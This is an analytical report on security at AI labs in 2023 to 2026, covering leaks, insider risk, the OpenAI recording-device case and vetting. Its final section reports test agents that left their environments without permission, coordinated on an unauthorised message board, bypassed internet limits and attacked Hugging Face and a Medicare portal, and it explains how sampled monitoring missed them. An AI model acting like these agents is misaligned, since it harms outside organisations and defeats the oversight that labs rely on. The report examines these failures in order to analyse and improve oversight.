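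In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The public learned of this more than a year later from a New York Times story based on two unnamed sources, reprinted as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Reuters later reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company.

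The weakness is evident in this description, which OpenAI presumably meant to be reassuring. Anyone who can pass for an employee can read a channel open to every employee, and staff were using these channels to discuss how the models worked. The hacker could therefore learn about OpenAI's methods without accessing the weights.

Executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign state. That belief may have been correct, but OpenAI reached it without asking the agencies best placed to check it, and a private individual could still sell the stolen information. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was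 Hacked*, quotes the company as saying it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

Staff, executives and directors all knew about the intrusion in 2023, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Some employees thought that if one hacker could get in, a foreign intelligence service could too.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

One of those employees was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm. Three unnamed people told Reuters that he wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members later that year. The title presumably meant that if China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology, the company was doing China's research for it. According to the Times, he argued in the memo that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other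 foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

It isn't clear whether he wrote the memo before or after the intrusion. Reuters reported that he shared it with directors after the hacker got in, which could mean he had already written it. But OpenAI said in 2024 that it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined the company. If so, he was responding to an earlier break-in. Reuters may have used "after" loosely, or its sources may have had a different incident in mind. The order matters because a warning written before a break-in would be much better evidence that management had neglected a known weakness.

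Either way, the memo gave some directors an assessment from someone other than the executives responsible for security. The executives would probably have told them about a private hacker and a flaw that OpenAI had since fixed, while Aschenbrenner argued that the company could not keep out a far more capable attacker.

OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company fired him for leaking other information and that the decision was politically motivated. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel on a podcast, Jackson reports, that he was dismissed after raising security concerns with the board. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

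Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a sensible rule against leaks and still enforce it more strictly against someone whose memo annoyed its executives. Judging whether that happened would require knowing exactly what he shared and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. Without those facts, the dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation. It may still have discouraged other staff, because they could see that a colleague who wrote to the board had lost his job, and most of them had no way to check why.

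### One repository for most of the code

Much of the staff's concern was about how much they themselves could read. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, called a monorepo, so that engineers could reuse one another's work and fix a shared component once for everybody. But according to the five people who spoke to Reuters, anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

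This falls far short of least privilege, because anyone who could use the code had access, whatever project they worked on. Code review doesn't help, because engineers need a colleague's approval to change a file but not to read one. An audit log would record the reading, but an engineer tracing a fault through unfamiliar code looks much like one collecting secrets. At Google, Ding copied documents that his job entitled him to read, and someone with the same intentions and access to a monorepo could have copied far more.

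The repository's size and complexity may once have given some protection, because an intruder had to know where to look, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. The same five people said OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on the code-hosting site GitHub. One of them and OpenAI said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said that the monorepo contains neither all its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. If accurate, this is a good answer about the weights, because someone who could read the whole monorepo still could not copy a model from it. The reply is less convincing about methods, because some of the most sensitive work may still be in the monorepo, and less sensitive projects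 can also reveal useful techniques. Reuters also doesn't report when OpenAI set up the separate repositories, so the staff's complaints about earlier years could be accurate even if the controls are now strict.

Three people made a related complaint that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and OpenAI did not always check the modified versions for security problems. OpenAI more or less conceded that its past reviews were not regular by saying that it now conducts regular ones. It also said that it has a strong approach under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer since October 2024.

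### Information tenting and its cost

OpenAI eventually restricted who could see its most important projects. The Financial Times reported the changes in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company, and other outlets summarised its story. Under this form of compartmentalisation, which OpenAI called "information tenting", staff could see a project's code and data, or talk to its team about the work, only after the company had admitted them to the project. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the changes began in the summer of 2024. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space.

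OpenAI staff had to scan their fingerprints to enter certain areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a rule that kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection. The rule protects model weights well, but not methods that an employee can remember.

Granting access project by project is also compatible with employment law. Employees worried about Chinese espionage, but under federal and California law OpenAI cannot refuse to employ people because of their nationality. It can limit each person's access to the projects they need, a restriction that also applies to the many possible leakers who have no foreign ties.

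The changes reportedly sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Tenting could not have prevented this, because outsiders can do this kind of training, called distillation, using only the answers a model gives its users. OpenAI denied that the restrictions were a response to a particular incident. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* said the company was investing heavily because it wanted to lead the industry in security and privacy.

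Some staff found the restrictions hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) has the fullest version of the quotation, in which the same person adds that OpenAI later gave more people access to the things they needed without giving them access to other things. The person's original complaint was that permissions were too coarse. A researcher who needs one result from a closed project either goes without it or also receives the project's code, data and plans. Finer permissions solve this but require more administration.

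Besides slowing work, tenting has a drawback that is easier to overlook. It reduces not only the number of people who can leak a project but also the number who can notice that something is wrong with it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person admitted to a project independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year and a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a serious flaw in its safeguards. With 200 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%, and somebody will almost certainly report the flaw. With ten people, the chance of a leak drops to about 1%, and the chance that anybody reports the flaw to about 40%.

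If the company admits two more people whose job is to look for flaws, each with an even chance of finding this one, the chance of a report rises to about 85%, while the chance of a leak rises only to about 1.2%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and members of a small team tend to share blind spots, so ten people may do worse than the calculation suggests. Still, a lab could probably recover much of the scrutiny it loses through tenting by admitting a few reviewers who do not answer to the project's leader. Those reviewers would need enough time and technical knowledge to find problems, and somebody would have to act on their findings.

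### The emails about monitoring tests

The New York Times reported more specific warnings in September 2026. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) describes emails in which two employees told top executives they feared OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They sent the emails months before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

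This is the best documented of the staff warnings, because the reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. It is less clear whether the reporters also read the executives' answers. The two employees, whom the paper did not name, said that OpenAI then added no security measures. Two OpenAI employees, possibly the same ones, said that workers had raised concerns for months about testing and that the company had brushed them aside or acted too slowly. The reporters also saw messages in which employees asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety.

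If this account is right, the people with the authority to act received the warning and decided not to act on it. A better reporting channel would not have helped much, because the warning had already reached them through the existing one. Separation of duties might have helped. The executives weighed monitoring a test against meeting a release date, and a lab could give that decision to someone who isn't responsible for the date. It could also require whoever rejects such a warning to record the reasons under their own name. Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The paper did not say which executives had answered the emails.

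Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development. Brockman had already admitted in *The Defender’s Window*, an August post, that the company underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks.

That admission fits the employees' account, but it does not show that the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack. Hindsight also affects which warnings become public, because staff at a large company raise many worries and reporters look for the ones that preceded a disaster. To judge how OpenAI handles warnings in general, one would need to know how many it received and what it did about the others.

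### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, outsiders demonstrated the monorepo risk that staff had described. On 25 July, researchers from the security company Hacktron used an Anthropic model to help them break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the monorepo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, they submitted a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's private code as proof, then stopped and reported what they had found. They said they had neither studied nor downloaded the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid them $6,500.

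An intruder who takes over an employee's account can read whatever that employee can, so giving staff broad access also makes outside attacks more damaging. The break-in is weaker evidence about whether an intruder could have altered OpenAI's products, because a proposed change normally has no effect until someone approves it.

OpenAI did not welcome the demonstration at first. Frenkel and colleagues report that Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but later apologised. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, and his team told OpenAI's official reporting programme about a flaw that exposed users' chat logs on a compromised device. He said that the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. Pusateri said that OpenAI took immediate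 action on flaws that outside researchers reported. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a reporting route that works only for people with friends at the company serves both outsiders and employees poorly.

Anthropic also had a break-in that autumn. Cathedral Systems, a young security company founded by former staff of the US government's cost-cutting service DOGE, tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed. Its AI agents then took less than 12 hours to get in through business software that Anthropic bought from other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* lists meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages among the data the agents reached. Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, reports that employees had discussed advanced models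 in the Slack messages.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day. If so, the detective controls worked, but only after Cathedral had read internal conversations.

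The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral gains from alarming findings because it sells security services, including to the US government. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to play the findings down. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software suppliers.

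All of these break-ins involved Slack. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 read its Slack, Cathedral read Anthropic's, and Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron said his team's attack could have given him full access to OpenAI's. "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" he asked. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that an Anthropic developer who resigned publicly in September had made a similar criticism of his employer. None of these intruders is known to have reached model weights, but someone who understands the field may learn a good deal from researchers' messages.

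### The engineers moved to security

In August 2026, OpenAI put far more people to work on its defences. One unnamed person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* describes a "security sprint" involving 25 per cent of OpenAI's product engineers, apparently the same effort. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* describes a quarter of OpenAI's developers setting aside some time for the work. The proportion is fairly well supported, but the accounts may differ on how long the change was meant to last, since "reassigned" may suggest a lasting move and a sprint is temporary.

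OpenAI reports in *The defender’s window is closing* that it declared an internal "code red", which mobilised more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas. The work took priority over everything except critical business operations. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

That was quick, but it also means that OpenAI had at least 53 such issues open when the sprint began. Staff started by gathering existing findings into a shared backlog, so the company probably knew about some of the issues already. It doesn't say how many, and it was also using its latest models to find new ones. Even so, OpenAI's own account gives some support to the employees' complaint that it acted on problems too slowly. The account also shows a gap in accountability, because at first people had to find the right team to assign each flaw to. OpenAI later had AI agents match flaws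 to teams, and reports that 90.6% of the assignments were accepted.

Reuters published its story about the years of warnings on 3 November 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning another sprint and that its partner would be Cathedral, the company that had just broken into Anthropic. The timing may be a coincidence, since a company is unlikely to arrange such a partnership in a few days. Widmann said that OpenAI's recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

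The Times and Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would be. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, is one of the few critics from inside the company to have spoken under his own name. He wrote on X about the leaders of AI companies: "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". OpenAI put other work aside for the August sprint, which is evidence against the strongest version of that claim. But it did so after the Hugging Face attack, and the employees who wrote the emails had asked for better monitoring months earlier.

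## The recording device in an OpenAI conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Nine days later the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors have charged him with one count of illegally intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and as of late November no court had ruled on the allegations. Most of the public evidence comes from the criminal complaint and later prosecution filings, so it largely reflects the prosecution's side.

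### What prosecutors allege

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that in the summer of 2026 he began asking an internal AI tool about the company's meeting rooms. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, dates these questions to between 17 August and 16 September. From 24 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build, customise and hide a continuous audio recorder. Investigators attribute the prompts to Alfozan because the account shared several identifiers with his. According to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*, some of the prompts from 27 and 28 September concerned the device that OpenAI later found and included its MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of hardware on a network.

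OpenAI concluded that somebody installed the recorder around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Whoever installed it had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The room had no camera at the time, so there is no footage of the installation. Cameras elsewhere in the office filmed Alfozan near the room in September, about half a dozen times according to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* and eight times according to Kikar HaShabbat.

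OpenAI then added a camera. Prosecutors say that on 5 October it filmed Alfozan entering the room and checking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar recorder next to his wallet and identification.

The footage from 5 October is probably the strongest evidence against him apart from what was on his computer, because someone who didn't know about the recorder would have little reason to look there. The footage doesn't show why he wanted the recordings, and prosecutors didn't explain this in the complaint.

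### The defence and the bail rulings

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and that the Saudi consulate had offered to put up his entire bond. Tse doubted that Alfozan would lose anything by fleeing. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia.

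His lawyers offered innocent explanations for much of this. They said he had booked the trip before the investigation, that immigration rules required his wife to leave by 12 October, and that he was about to start parental leave. They also said the electronic devices investigators found at his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The defence asked again for his release and described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting. Prosecutors replied with a filing about hundreds of audio files on his computer. Prosecutor Nick Parker told Tse that the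 computer also held trade-secret material.

On 24 November, Tse nevertheless ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan must put up half the money himself, and three old friends guarantee the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor, observe a curfew and stay in northern California. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) adds that he may not contact OpenAI's employees or look at its information, except for material the court allows for his defence.

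The trial judge is Vince Chhabria, who also presided over Linwei Ding's trial. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027 and worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should. Alfozan's lawyers had asked for a speedy trial but now plan to seek a delay. He faces up to five years in prison.

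### An empty card and 160 hours of audio

Prosecutors stated in the complaint that OpenAI's investigation had recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. In November, they said that Alfozan had more than 160 hours of recordings. These were on his personal laptop, which investigators examined later. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) cites a court filing in which prosecutors described audio files sorted by date, renamed by content and accompanied by AI-generated transcripts. Alfozan had also uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox.

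Failing to recover files from a card doesn't prove that the device recorded nothing. Encryption may have made the files unreadable. The device may have sent sound over Wi-Fi without storing it, since some of the chatbot prompts concerned Wi-Fi and live listening. It may also have failed.

The source of the 160 hours is less clear. Antena 3 attributes them to the recorder wrapped in toilet paper, but if someone installed that device on 28 September and OpenAI found it on 30 September, it could have recorded at most 72 hours in that time. Prosecutors say that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. He could have placed the same recorder there earlier or used another device, such as the one in his bag.

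The 160-hour total may also include recordings unrelated to OpenAI. Parker counted 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices and said dozens of them were of meetings at the company. Until prosecutors publish a breakdown, the total is best read as the length of the whole collection, not the amount of confidential conversation he recorded.

OpenAI staff found this recorder within about two days, during a routine check, according to Antena 3. But if the September recordings are what prosecutors say they are, staff also missed weeks of earlier recording, and OpenAI's detection was much less impressive than it first appeared. Someone who installs a device after one check and removes it before the next will escape notice, so detection depends heavily on the interval between checks, which OpenAI has not published.

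In October, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Prosecutors have since described the files on his laptop, but nothing they have said contradicts OpenAI's statement. The statement covers only those three categories, however. People in the room discussed research, product plans, commercial deals and dealings with governments, and prosecutors say that at least one recording captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. They also allege that Alfozan photographed a confidential document setting out the terms of a deal with another company.

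OpenAI's information tenting keeps information about different projects separate, but executives have to compare those projects when they meet to decide which get money and computing power. A recorder in their meeting room could therefore capture information about many projects at once.

### A booking rule and an open door

Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, only executives and their assistants could book it. Published accounts don't indicate whether or how OpenAI secured the door.

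A booking system determines who may reserve a room, but it doesn't stop anyone from walking in while the room is empty. If Alfozan entered on Monday, 28 September, either no lock kept him out or he got past one. It seems more likely that this was an ordinary unlocked meeting room, though that is only an inference. His alleged entry on 5 October is weaker evidence for this, because by then OpenAI was trying to catch whoever had planted the recorder and might have left the door unlocked deliberately.

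It isn't public whether this room was in one of the areas OpenAI protected with fingerprint scans. A lab naturally puts its best locks where it keeps computers and model weights, but it can easily treat a meeting room as shared space, even when people discuss the same secrets there.

A badge reader on the door would enforce the booking rule and record each entry, though someone could use a colleague's badge, as an intern used Ding's at Google. A fingerprint reader solves that problem, but an employee can still follow a colleague through the door, and cleaners and technicians need access too. A camera inside helps establish who came in, but it may also film screens and whiteboards during confidential meetings, so the lab has to control who can watch the footage.

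Cheaper measures would make bugging a room harder. The recorder used a small circuit board that sells for $24 on Amazon, although OpenAI called the device "sophisticated". It was plugged into one of the television's USB ports. If it relied on that port for power, disabling or covering the port would have forced whoever planted it to use a battery and come back to change it. Scanning for unfamiliar Wi-Fi equipment might also reveal a recorder that transmits, but not one that only stores sound.

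### Asking an AI tool where executives meet

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an internal "productivity tool" to look for the times and locations of meetings. In a large company, that information is scattered across calendars, room lists, documents and chat messages. He allegedly asked about building addresses, the size of meeting rooms, their calendars, and where senior executives met one another and outside partners. Kikar HaShabbat reports that he also asked for a list of the day's meetings in a particular room.

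Antena 3 identifies the tool as Codex, one of OpenAI's AI products. It reports that Alfozan repeatedly asked for details of meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he allegedly asked for any internal context about the visit, including Slack messages.

An assistant of this kind usually searches the sources a company has connected to it and combines the results into one answer. Suppose every employee can read the room directory, an executive's calendar shows when she is busy, and a message in an open channel mentions that visitors are coming on Wednesday. None of these facts is especially sensitive, but together they may be enough for someone to work out where to put a recorder and on which day. Without the assistant, an employee would have to know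 where to look and spend time piecing the facts together, or ask a colleague who might wonder why he wanted to know.

Checking permissions on each file does not fully solve this. The published accounts describe Alfozan's questions but not the tool's answers, so he may have had permission to see everything it returned. If so, OpenAI would need to make the underlying sources less revealing, for example by hiding the titles, locations and guests of executive meetings from anyone not invited. Some staff would find this inconvenient because they use shared calendars to find each other.

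OpenAI could also use the record of questions as a detective control. If an engineer asked where executives meet and then what was on in that room that day, a program could flag the pattern for a security analyst. The questions reportedly began more than six weeks before OpenAI found the recorder. But new staff, event organisers and people hosting visitors ask similar questions for good reasons, so many alerts would be false alarms. Alerts would be more useful if analysts could compare them with other evidence, such as repeated visits to a part of the building where the person had no meetings. That would be close surveillance of employees, and a company would need to limit who could run such comparisons and why.

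### What vetting could have found

Alfozan's Saudi connections were largely public. He studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and became a permanent US resident in 2020. The Los Angeles Times reports that RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, lists him as a venture partner and that a Saudi prince became a partner there at around the same time. On a podcast, Alfozan talked about building expertise in the United States before returning home. A background check could have found much of this, but the company would still have had to decide what it meant, since many engineers born abroad keep professional ties there and hope to go back, and very few of them secretly record their employers.

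A check at recruitment may have been too early to find the contacts that prosecutors stress most. Alfozan's reported contact with Saudi ministry officials took place in August and September 2026, more than a year after OpenAI hired him. That contact was not entirely secret, since the communications minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. A rule requiring staff to declare outside roles and foreign government contacts, and to update those declarations regularly, would suit this problem better than a one-off check. But it depends on honest answers, and Ding declared none of his outside jobs to Google.

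Some people want labs to go much further. In a 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for intensive vetting and security clearances at AI labs. Applicants for a US clearance answer detailed questions about foreign contacts, money and past conduct, and investigators check the answers. Companies can't grant clearances, and the government ordinarily gives them only to citizens. Requiring clearances for all technical staff would therefore exclude permanent residents, however good their records, including many researchers American labs depend on.

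A lab could limit the burden by vetting only people with access to its most sensitive assets. This is sensible, but it might not have covered Alfozan, who was not supposed to be in the executive conference room. Vetting people according to their access works only if the lab also keeps them out of rooms and systems they are not authorized to use.

### False identities in remote hiring

Background checks face a more basic problem when applicants lie about who they are. North Korean workers have used stolen or invented identities to get remote technology jobs at Western companies, sending their wages home and sometimes stealing data. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed that it had hired one of them as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because he was using the stolen identity of an American with no criminal record.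 KnowBe4 caught him when malware appeared on the laptop it had sent him.

The remedy is to check that the person who interviewed is also the person who does the work. An employer can require a new recruit to collect the laptop in person, show original documents and appear in person again later. This is inconvenient for honest remote staff but doesn't require the employer to judge anyone's loyalty. It would not have helped with Ding or Alfozan, who both worked under their own names.

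### The dispute over nationality

Senior officials quickly presented the Alfozan case as a matter of national security. Kash Patel, the FBI director, described protecting American AI as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Prosecutors argued at the first bail hearing that Alfozan's connections to the Saudi government helped make him a danger to the country. But National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* points out that the complaint did not establish that the Saudi government had directed or taken part in anything. William Pernik, one of Alfozan's lawyers, asked people not to make assumptions based on his nationality.

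There is a serious argument for looking more closely at foreign ties, because a government can threaten an employee's relatives at home or offer the employee money and a prestigious job there. But citizenship is a poor measure of that pressure. Alfozan's lawyers said he was about to become a US citizen, which would not have changed his family, friends or business interests. An American-born employee with large debts or a lucrative foreign offer may be easier to recruit than a foreign colleague with neither.

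Treating nationality as a warning sign creates practical problems even where employment law leaves room for it. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, and ended it in 2022 after critics said it encouraged suspicion of researchers of Chinese descent. Several of its cases against academics had collapsed. Labs that gained a similar reputation would find it harder to recruit, and employees who felt under suspicion might be less willing to report security problems.

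The Ding and Alfozan cases can't show how much extra risk, if any, foreign nationals pose. Counterintelligence agencies look for foreign connections, so the cases they bring tend to involve such connections. Alfozan was also reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, which makes any estimate of risk by nationality meaningless.

Vetting predicts betrayal badly, even without using nationality, because so few people betray their employers. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical polygraph screening of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. At a level of accuracy the committee considered generous, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees, so investigators would have to clear roughly 200 of them for every spy they caught. The other two spies would pass, as Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with a full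 clearance, did on two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

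## Model tests that reached outside systems in 2026: how long the labs took to notice

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing acted without permission on other organisations' computer systems. A lab can vet an employee before giving her access, but it tests a model partly because it doesn't yet know what the model will do. The lab therefore depends on people to watch the test, tell the right colleagues what they see and stop the test if necessary. Both companies have published enough dates to show how well this oversight worked.

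### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before that.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. OpenAI says in its technical report that responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity caused a shared internal service to fail, and the next day responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took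 the service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were reaching the internet again.

In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed, or did not understand what it meant. Two groups of staff, one of them incident responders, had already seen it. This mattered because the leaders had to decide what kind of problem they were facing. They appear to have treated it as a flaw in one service, so they repaired the service and let the tests continue.

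OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on whether it should have responded sooner. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have", and in it OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes warnings that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on. The failures to act are harder to excuse, since by 27 June the responders already had much of the information they needed.

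Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network, but nobody yet saw a connection to the attack. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

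OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents nine days after the first intrusion and about eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, within five days. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its role, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The Australian Medicare portal

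An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI seems to have noticed before the Australians did, which is better than learning from the victim. But it then took between 10 and 40 days to tell them, whereas it had informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. During such a delay, the people who run the affected system have little reason to look for damage or change their passwords. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of further incidents, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia. That number may have made notification a large job, but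 it doesn't explain the delay in notifying a government health portal.

### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

Anthropic began looking for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. The review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began on Thursday 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Staff found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By Friday they had identified three incidents, the earliest dating from April. On Monday they told the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company in whose test environments the incidents had occurred.

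The earliest incident went undetected for somewhere between 85 and 114 days. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, a public software registry's security system automatically removed a harmful file the model had uploaded, but this did not lead anyone to trace the file to Anthropic.

Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find incidents it had missed for months. The transcripts had existed all along, much as Google's logs of Linwei Ding's uploads had. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally ran automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so a random 1% sample would have had roughly a 6% chance of including any of them. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its actual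 sample.

The July review was also incomplete, because the AI agent that searched the records missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude examined those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

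### How the delays compare

Companies gave only the month for some dates, so several of these lags are ranges. The table also includes an OpenAI incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot.

| Incident | Began | Lab knew | Detection lag | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face |
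| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | Apparently OpenAI |
| Anthropic: earliest of the three first disclosed | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | 182 to 242 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes | OpenAI |

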